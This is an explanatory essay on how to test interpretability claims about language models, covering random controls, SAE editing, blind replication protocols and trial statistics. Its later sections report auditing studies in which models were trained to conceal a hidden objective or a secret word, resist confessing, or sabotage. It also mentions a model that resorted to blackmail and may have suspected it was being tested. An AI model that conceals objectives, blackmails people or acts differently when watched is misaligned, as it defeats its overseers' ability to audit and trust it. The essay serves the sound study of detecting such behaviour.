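
For one common type of SAE, the ordinarily trained version scored about 0.72 to 0.74 on the edits at most settings. The partly restricted version did as well or better, reaching 0.78 at one setting, and its labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary training. The version with fully random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the edits. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that success at editing cannot distinguish learned features from a large supply of random directions.

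That conclusion is too strong, for two reasons. First, the partly restricted directions could still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction perpendicular to the start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

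Second, an edit that did nothing would change none of the intended facts and preserve all the others, so it would score about 0.5. The fully random directions beat this by 0.07 to 0.12, while the ordinary SAE beat it by 0.22 to 0.24. So learning the directions helped, but random ones achieved a third to a half of the improvement. Random directions may score this well partly because the test uses training to select which feature strengths to replace, and so can search 73,728 directions for a combination that works.

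An edit is stronger evidence about a feature the more it outperforms the same procedure with random directions. A study that reported a score of 0.6 without this comparison might have presented it as a moderate success.

#### The model can repair itself

If removing a component has little effect, that is only weak evidence that the component does nothing. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers removed attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, and later components partly made up for the loss. The amount of this self-repair varied with the input.

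An intervention's effect can also be misleadingly large. In zebra finches, briefly silencing a brain region disrupts singing at once, but permanently damaging it disrupts singing only temporarily. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that depend on the region. Setting an activation to zero might likewise disturb later layers, especially if they never receive such a value in normal use.

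Removing several components together can help reveal backups. In the network with pathways A and B, removing either one would change nothing, but if both were removed, the network would no longer produce the answer. Before a mouse moves, both halves of one brain region show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly returned to normal, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. This suggests that each half can restore the other's activity.

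#### The edit can open a new route

Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit can produce the predicted answer through a pathway that the model would not otherwise use. Interventions can also mislead when researchers use them to match a simple algorithm to a network, by checking that changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. Méloux and colleagues cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, in general, existing methods for doing this can find matches in random networks. Interventions therefore need the random-network control too, especially when researchers search through many possible matches.

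#### Steering a word can change the text instead of the thought

Gurnee and colleagues suppressed words connected with being tested, then let Claude write a response. Because J-lens directions correspond to words, a change in Claude's behavior is hard to interpret. The edit might have removed a suspicion that it was in a test, or, as Nanda points out in the responses collected in Dehaene and colleagues, it might simply have stopped Claude from writing those words. A model's earlier text influences what it writes next, so a response that never mentions a test may develop differently even if the suspicion remains.

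Nanda still expects part of the effect to be real, because Claude had originally never resorted to blackmail, even in responses that did not mention testing. One way to test this would be to leave the activations alone and forbid the model to mention testing. If its behavior changed just as much, the intervention would not be evidence about a hidden thought. Experiments that measure a single next word, such as the swap from "spider" to "ant", avoid this problem because the model has no new text to read.

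Removing a J-lens direction may also leave much of the concept in place, because the lens only approximates the concept's direction. Researchers sometimes compensate by pushing the activation in the opposite direction, but Nanda warns that this also magnifies the errors in the approximation.

### Recovered features that do nothing

The audit of a tiny network that Bal published in July 2026 also included interventions. For each of the network's 22 known features, Bal ran three tests on the dictionary entry with the most similar direction:

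1. Present the feature on its own 500 times and count how often the entry becomes active.
2. Set the entry to zero and measure how far the network's output for that feature falls, compared with the average change in its outputs for other features.
3. Present inputs without the feature, switch the entry on and measure how far the output for that feature rises.

Bal calls an entry causally inert if it never becomes active in the first test. The paper's headline figure, that up to 77% of recovered features were inert, comes from the 17 inert entries in the degraded SAE. This figure is misleading because the degraded SAE had not recovered all 22 features. Bal counted the nearest entry for every feature, even when its similarity was below the 0.90 needed for a recovery.

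Bal later retrained both SAEs with stricter settings that made the calculations exactly repeatable:

| | Well-trained SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First runs: features recovered | All 22 | 11% on average |
| First runs: nearest entries that were inert | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Later run: features recovered | All 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Later run: recovered features that were inert | 2 of 22 | 3 of 18 |

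Bal explains that training under the new settings produced different weights. But the share of features that the degraded SAE recovered rose from 11% to 82%, so neither run gives a reliable rate for poor SAEs in general. Even the later counts differed slightly between Linux and Windows.

The result for the well-trained SAE is more secure because it had two inert features in each run. In the later run, both belonged to pairs of opposite features that share one dictionary entry. Better training would not solve this, since it would only make the shared direction more exact.

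These two features also gave opposite results in the second and third tests. Setting the entry to zero had no effect, because it was already zero. But pushing the activation along the entry, in the right direction, moved the intended output 310 times as much as the other outputs for one feature and 203 times as much for the other. An intervention therefore supports only the use it tests. A researcher who tested only steering would have judged both entries excellent, but a monitor built on them would never have detected either feature.

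Bal's first version of the steering test pushed some entries the wrong way and gave an effect of exactly zero. A trial on a case with a known answer revealed the mistake. Without that positive control, Bal would have concluded that these entries could not steer anything.

Results on a real model were much weaker. Using a looser standard of 0.5, Bal matched seven concepts to entries in the SAE for GPT-2 small. Removing one of these entries typically affected the concept's own words only 1.6 times as much as words for other concepts, compared with 134 times in the well-trained toy SAE. One GPT-2 entry was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal estimated each concept's direction from a few prompts, which may partly explain the weaker results. But the low ratio suggests that even an entry that becomes active at the right time may have little specific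 connection to its concept.

### What can pass both controls and still be wrong

A finding that disappears in randomized networks depends on the trained weights, not just on the text and the architecture. If editing along a direction also works much better than random edits of the same size, the direction probably does more than reflect the input or disrupt the model. Neither control tests whether researchers have named the feature correctly.

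Suppose a direction in Claude's activations seems to represent the suspicion that it is being tested. The direction does not appear in randomized networks, and pushing the activations along it makes Claude behave more cautiously, while random pushes do not. Both controls would give the same results if the direction instead represented artificial-looking text and Claude had learned to be careful with such text.

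Hu and colleagues describe this as the difference between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. To identify its role, researchers have to find cases where the competing descriptions predict different results. Here, they could use a test that looks completely realistic but that Claude has other reasons to recognize as a test, and a clumsy, artificial prompt that Claude has good reason to believe is real. If the direction is active for the clumsy prompt but not for the realistic test, "suspicion of being tested" is the wrong name for it.

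## A replication protocol with blind tests

When researchers test a feature's proposed name against the closest alternative, the judge should not know which result to expect. In 1904, Wood asked for a blind test of N-rays in which one person would choose the screen for each photograph and another would make the exposures, but Blondlot never ran it.

The protocol in this table applies the same idea to model features. Researchers already use most of the steps somewhere, but step 4 and the combination as a whole are only proposals.

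| Step | Error it can catch | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim, its level and a prediction that could fail | A claim so vague that any result fits it | Proposed for conference checklists |
| 2. Register and freeze the analysis | Choosing the analysis after seeing the results | Established in psychology, used in some interpretability papers |
| 3. Run positive and negative controls | A tool that misses known signals or finds absent ones | Established, but not routine |
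| 4. Have a third party code real, sham and randomized cases | Analysts and judges who find what they expect | Proposal |
| 5. Use judges from another model family, and people | A blind spot that the judge shares with the model | Both in use; requiring both is a proposal |
| 6. Repeat with a second method | A pattern that the first method creates | Established |
| 7. Report every test | A lucky result from a long search | Established in psychology, used in some interpretability papers |

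### A claim that could turn out false

Suppose a team working on Gemma 3 27B, an open model with a released verbalizer, reports that verbalizers can reveal when a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer. The claim could easily be false, since Denamganaï found that verbalizer descriptions for two smaller models never mentioned the hint.

*Position* (2026) proposes that conferences require authors to say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim or only reporting an association. Authors would also have to test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it. The checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, is less demanding. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reprints this checklist, which requires authors to offer "some reasonable avenue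 for reproducibility" but not to release code.

In the hint example, the claim is that the descriptions carry information about whether the hint changed Gemma's answer. This is the first part of claim (b) because it concerns what one model contains, not what it uses. The closest rival explanation is that the descriptions convey only how hard the question was, and Gemma follows hints more often on hard questions.

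Each pair contains one description from a case where the hint changed the answer and one from a case where it did not. The prediction is that a judge who reads both will pick the right one in at least 15 of 20 pairs, and will do better than someone who reads only the questions.

To find out whether a hint mattered, researchers can remove it and ask again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this with many kinds of prompt edits in *Would this change your answer?*, collecting 30 responses to each version. They counted an edit as changing a behavior if the behavior's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if the rate moved by at most 15. The same thresholds would let researchers label which hints mattered and exclude the cases in between.

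### Freezing the analysis

In step 2, the team writes down the layer, the token position, the verbalizer's settings, the number of pairs and the pass mark, and deposits the file with an archive that records the date. Otherwise the team could try six layers and report only the one that worked. Méloux and colleagues recount that psychologists adopted this practice, called registration, after many of their findings failed to replicate.

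Registration matters most when a result is unwelcome. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) predicted how a geometric property of SAE features in Gemma would behave, and fixed the decision rule and the smallest difference that would count before the measurements were examined. The result was the opposite of the prediction, and under the fixed rule it could not be called a success.

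For *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), researchers deposited their protocol with an outside archive and planned not to look at any results until all sixty training runs had finished. But their software evaluated each run as soon as it ended, so they had seen outcomes before they corrected a count and issued the verdict. They disclosed this and said they made no changes to the protocol based on the outcomes. Readers would not have to take their word for that if someone else had held the results.

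Freezing an analysis does nothing to improve it. Blondlot could have registered his prism experiment in advance and still obtained his refractive indices.

### Coding real, sham and randomized cases

For the hint test, a third party prepares 60 pairs of activations:

- **20 real pairs.** Both prompts contain a hint and Gemma gave the hinted answer both times, but the hint changed its answer in only one of them.
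- **20 sham pairs.** The third party starts with pairs of the same kind, then replaces both activations with ones from unrelated conversations.
- **20 randomized pairs.** The third party runs prompts like those in the real pairs through a copy of Gemma with random weights.

The third party gives every activation a random number and tosses a coin to decide the order within each pair. The analyst applies the frozen settings to the numbered activations and passes the descriptions to the judge. The judge picks one description from each pair, and nobody opens the key until the judge has finished all 60 pairs.

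In the sham pairs, the descriptions have nothing to do with the hint, so the judge should get about 10 of 20 right. A much higher score would mean that something else reveals the answer, as the number of marked tokens did in the Neuronpedia data that Chen examined. The randomized pairs keep the text but remove everything Gemma learned, so success there would suggest that the method only passes on the text. But descriptions of random activations may be garbled enough for a judge to recognize, so the sham pairs are the better check on the judge.

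The test also needs a positive control. Denamganaï showed that a simple classifier could detect the hint's effect from the smaller models' activations. The third party should check that a classifier can also do this for Gemma 3 27B. If it can't, a failure by the judge is not evidence against the verbalizer, because the activations may not have contained any information about the hint's effect.

### How many trials are enough?

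Wood's three-trial test of the prism's direction was weak on its own. Someone guessing would have a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right and the same chance of getting all three wrong. An observer who identified the position correctly 60% of the time would still get all three wrong in about 6% of such tests.

Someone guessing on 20 trials is equally likely to produce any of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of right and wrong answers. Of these, 21,700 contain at least 15 right answers, so a guesser would score 15 or more about 2% of the time. Fourteen right answers would not meet the usual 5% standard, because a guesser would get at least that many 5.8% of the time.

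A good test also has to give a capable judge a fair chance of passing:

| Trials | Right answers needed | Passes by guessing | Passes if right 70% of the time | Passes if right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 12.5% | 34% | 51% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 42% | 80% |
| 50 | 33 | 1.6% | 78% | 99% |

A judge who is right 80% of the time is therefore about 39 times as likely to pass the 20-trial test as one who is guessing, but only about 4 times as likely to pass the three-trial test. Twenty trials are still too few for a weaker signal, since a judge who is right 70% of the time would fail more often than not.

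Suppose the judge gets 15 of the 20 real pairs right, along with 11 of the sham pairs and 9 of the randomized ones. The judge is probably not guessing. But a second judge, who reads only the questions, gets 12 of the real pairs right. If the two judges disagree about seven pairs, the first is right on five of them and the second on two. If the descriptions added nothing, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favor either judge, and there would be a 23% chance that the first would be right on at least five of the seven.

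The first part of the prediction passed, but the second has not. Showing that a judge does better than another reader takes many more trials than showing that the judge does better than guessing. With 100 pairs and the same proportions, the first judge would be right in 25 of 35 disagreements, and chance would produce at least that many only 0.8% of the time.

Interpretability researchers already use forced-choice tests, often small ones. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which steers the output on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in each group. If every group had four features and passing required at least six correct first choices out of ten, a judge who guessed would pass 2% of the time. A judge who was right half the time would pass only 38% of the time.

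### Judges, second methods and full reporting

In step 5, at least one judge comes from a different model family than the model under test, and people read the same pairs independently. Torrielli and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to judge descriptions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama activations, and they list relying on a single judge as a limitation. For the hint test, two people from outside the team could read all 60 pairs, which would also show whether the model judge misses something obvious to people. Adding language models as judges would help less, because their errors are correlated.

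For step 6, the team could copy activations from a run without the hint into a run with it. If Gemma goes back to the answer it gave without the hint, the activations that were replaced carried the hint's influence. This would also test the second part of claim (b), that the model uses what the verbalizer describes.

A second dataset is also useful. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) registered its main interventions in advance, labelled later analyses as post hoc, and then repeated 102 of its experimental conditions on different text. One finding held only on the original dataset, and the paper demoted it.

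Step 7 is needed because an unreported search can make a strict test easy to pass. If a team tries 20 useless features and each has a 2.1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 34%. The team could compensate by requiring 17 right answers out of 20, which a guessing judge would reach 0.13% of the time. But a judge who is right 80% of the time would reach 17 in only 41% of tests, so a team that tries many features also needs to run more trials.

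*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) is a good example of how to report results. It lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and the researchers never reclassified an unscoreable one. They also trained models with three extra seeds and set them aside, unexamined, for a later replication.

Torrielli and colleagues were honest about the poor performance of a signal they favored. Before their main runs, they registered it as their predictor of which tokens had useful descriptions, because it had done best in a pilot. On one dataset, they reported that it scored 0.72 for Gemma 3 27B when they pooled all the transcripts, but only 0.51 within individual transcripts, where 0.50 is chance.

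### Blind tests with known answers

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known blind test of interpretability tools, an auditing game. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training. The researchers first trained the model on invented research documents about 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

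*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

Nobody can guess an objective like this the way they might guess "left" or "right", so three successes out of four are much better evidence than three correct answers in a test like Wood's. But the players had a whole set of tools, including a search of the training data, so the game cannot show how much any one tool contributed. Players also cannot play again once they know the answer.

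#### Agents that use a verbalizer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the test repeatable by replacing the human teams with agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it lacked information about the 2025 paper. Agents with a verbalizer found the hidden objective even without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. Agents that could search only the pretraining data found the invented documents there almost at once, and the verbalizer added nothing.

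The invented documents were not in the verbalizer's own training data either, although the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model and so had already absorbed them. This is a good result, but knowledge of the answer shaped the test in two ways:

- The researchers used a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. A verbalizer for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.
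- Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using a rubric with a new clause that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until Opus agreed with them, and then froze it.

The clause may well be fair, and freezing the rubric was right. But the auditor, the grader and the target were all Claude models. Outside graders who did not know which tools each agent had used would have made the result more convincing. Outsiders can now set up a similar test, because Anthropic released an open-source replication of the altered model in December 2025.

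#### Models with a secret word

Torrielli and colleagues ran a test that hardly needs a judge. They trained four open models to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, with a separate version for each of "moon", "ship" and "snow", which made twelve models. They then applied Anthropic's released verbalizers, made for the original models, to these twelve without further training. The verbalizers produced the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

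The design includes a negative control. Four of the prompts asked for the secret and contained none of the three words. On these, the verbalizers named the model's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and a word that belonged to another model at no more than 2.8%. Even comparing 12% with 2.8%, a description was about four times as likely to name the right secret as a wrong one.

The researchers knew which three words to look for. An auditor without that list would have to notice that "moon" kept appearing, even though most of the descriptions never mentioned it. A blind test would give the descriptions to people who did not know the three words and ask them to name the secret.

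### Are planted behaviors easier to find?

A tool that finds a planted secret may still miss a behavior that arose on its own. Training a model intensively on one narrow subject can leave that subject active almost everywhere. Nanda raises this doubt about the J-lens results on the Marks model in Dehaene and colleagues.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They trained three harmless behaviors into small open models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods to produce 61 models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same behavior showed it about equally often.

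The tools still did much better on some models than on others. Behaviors were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into the original training data, which is more realistic than adding them afterwards. They were generally harder still in models that had learned them by imitating another altered model. A benchmark that uses only one training method may therefore misrepresent how well a tool works.

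Blinding in the study also differed between tools. For activation oracles and steering, an investigator who did not know the behavior proposed an explanation, and a separate judge, who knew the behavior, scored it. For the logit lens and J-lens, the scoring used the known behavior to decide which words were relevant. The scores for these two lenses therefore show that relevant words were present, but not that anyone would have recognized them without knowing the behavior.

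AuditBench, which has 56 models with 14 planted behaviors, produced similar results. Across all the tools, an agent found the behavior in 51% of attempts on the easiest type of model and 22% on the hardest, even though it could submit ten guesses each time. On the easiest type, tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40% to 47%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. The best tool generated many varied prompts for the model to complete, without examining the model's internals, and raised the success rate across all the models from 36% to 58%.

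Better training methods may narrow the gap between planted and natural behaviors. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted demographic biases in models that reason about medical cases. They recommend checking that an altered model shows the bias, keeps its general abilities, and has activations that still look natural.

#### A test on natural behaviors

Karvonen and colleagues ran models on real user prompts and looked for surprising responses, rather than planting behaviors. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 27B gave the output range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30.

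Claude Opus 4.8 then read the transcript and predicted whether a proposed edit would change the behavior. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a verbalizer or an SAE. None of these tools improved its predictions, for either Gemma 3 27B or the smaller Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Several of the researchers had helped build the oracles and verbalizers, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

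Their suggested explanation is that a planted secret stands out because it shows up as a concept absent from the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behavior is usually visible in the prompt and the reader is missing its connection to the behavior. The verbalizer's descriptions stated such a connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behavior.

Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four case studies Anthropic published in support of verbalizers, including the model that answered English questions in Russian. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone. This weakens the argument that the researchers could have found the answer only from the activations, although a guess gives no reason to prefer one cause over another.

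The study covered only behaviors whose cause an edit to the prompt could reveal, and its tools could only read activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment. A hidden suspicion might be easier or harder to detect. Still, the objection about planted behaviors is largely right. They are useful as positive controls, especially when researchers plant them in several ways, and a tool that misses them deserves little trust. Before relying on a tool that finds them, researchers should also test it on natural behaviors with a known cause, such as answers that changed because of a hint.

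### What outsiders can check on a closed model

Outsiders can run all seven steps on an open model, and the tools are getting easier to use. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced a standardized interpretability engine in August 2026 and data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November. But if most replications run on the same engine, a bug in it could affect them all, so at least one should use separate code.

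Testing a claim about Claude or GPT requires the developer's help. In the hint test, an outsider could use the public interface to test which hints changed Claude's answers and keep the results private. Anthropic would compute the descriptions and send them back labeled with code numbers.

Under this arrangement, Anthropic could work out the key by removing the hints itself. To prevent this, it would have to deposit the descriptions before running anything else, and an outsider could confirm the order only by watching the work or inspecting a reliable log. The outsider would also need some assurance that the descriptions came from the model in question. Both sides therefore need to supervise this kind of access, the developer to protect its weights and the outsider to protect the test.

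This protocol has partial precedents. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache read drafts of the J-lens paper and proposed showing a model the same stimulus at different strengths, such as an image at varying contrast, to see whether its representation in the J-space switches on abruptly. Anthropic then added a related analysis in which the model was given ambiguous evidence, and found that the J-space quickly settles on one interpretation in the later layers. The neuroscientists had raised the question before they saw the result, but Anthropic ran the analysis itself. Anthropic and OpenAI also assessed the alignment of each other's models in 2025, so competitors can agree on some forms of access.

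A separate team inside the company can go further, because it can use the weights. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a test of whether its usual checks before release could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. To make such a test blind, one team would plant the behavior and another would investigate without knowing what it was. This would remove one source of error, but the teams would still share an employer, its tools and an interest in the outcome.

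Some claims cannot be checked even with full access. For example, nobody has ground truth for whether Claude suspected it was being tested when it never said so. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic's published safety assessments use interpretability tools for this kind of question, usually with a warning about how far to trust them. Testing the same tool on questions with known answers can raise or lower confidence in it, but cannot establish whether its answer in a particular case is correct. Outsiders also cannot tell how many unsuccessful analyses a company left out, unless it registered them all beforehand.

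### Replication by coding agents

Replication now takes much less work. Nanda writes in Dehaene and colleagues that a coding agent given the J-lens paper reproduced the method "pretty well", though he recommends checking its work and reading some of the results by hand. His team also made a J-lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight H200 chips, using four passages of text.

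*Mechanist* (2026) presents an AI system for interpretability research and tests it by having it reproduce 16 recent interpretability papers. The evaluation scored the system on questions such as whether it used real interventions to support causal claims and whether its reported results came from experiments it had actually run. The system scored 92.2% for carrying out experiments and 86.5% for analyzing results, and did about 9 to 13 percentage points better than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These scores measure how soundly the system worked, but an agent can soundly reproduce a flawed experiment and get the same wrong answer.

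An agent from the laboratory under test is also a shared source of error. If Claude writes the code to check a claim about Claude, its mistakes may resemble those of the Claude models that labelled or judged the original results. It may also have read the paper during training and keep debugging until its numbers match the published ones. An agent from another developer would avoid the first problem but not the second.

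Coded cases help with both. The third party can give the agent trained and randomized networks without saying which is which. If the agent reports a workspace in a randomized network, its other positive reports deserve little weight.

Because agents are cheap to run, a third party could also use them to test how much a result depends on the analyst. It could give the same question and data to 20 agents from several developers and let each choose its own layer, prompts and threshold, much as the 70 brain-imaging teams chose their own analysis methods. Agents built on the same model would tend to make the same choices, so the spread of their answers would probably understate the uncertainty.

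The low cost makes registration more important. An agent that tries 100 independent analyses of a useless feature overnight, each with a 2.1% chance of passing, has an 88% chance of finding at least one that passes. The software that runs the agent should therefore record every analysis the agent starts, and the researchers should publish that record with the result.
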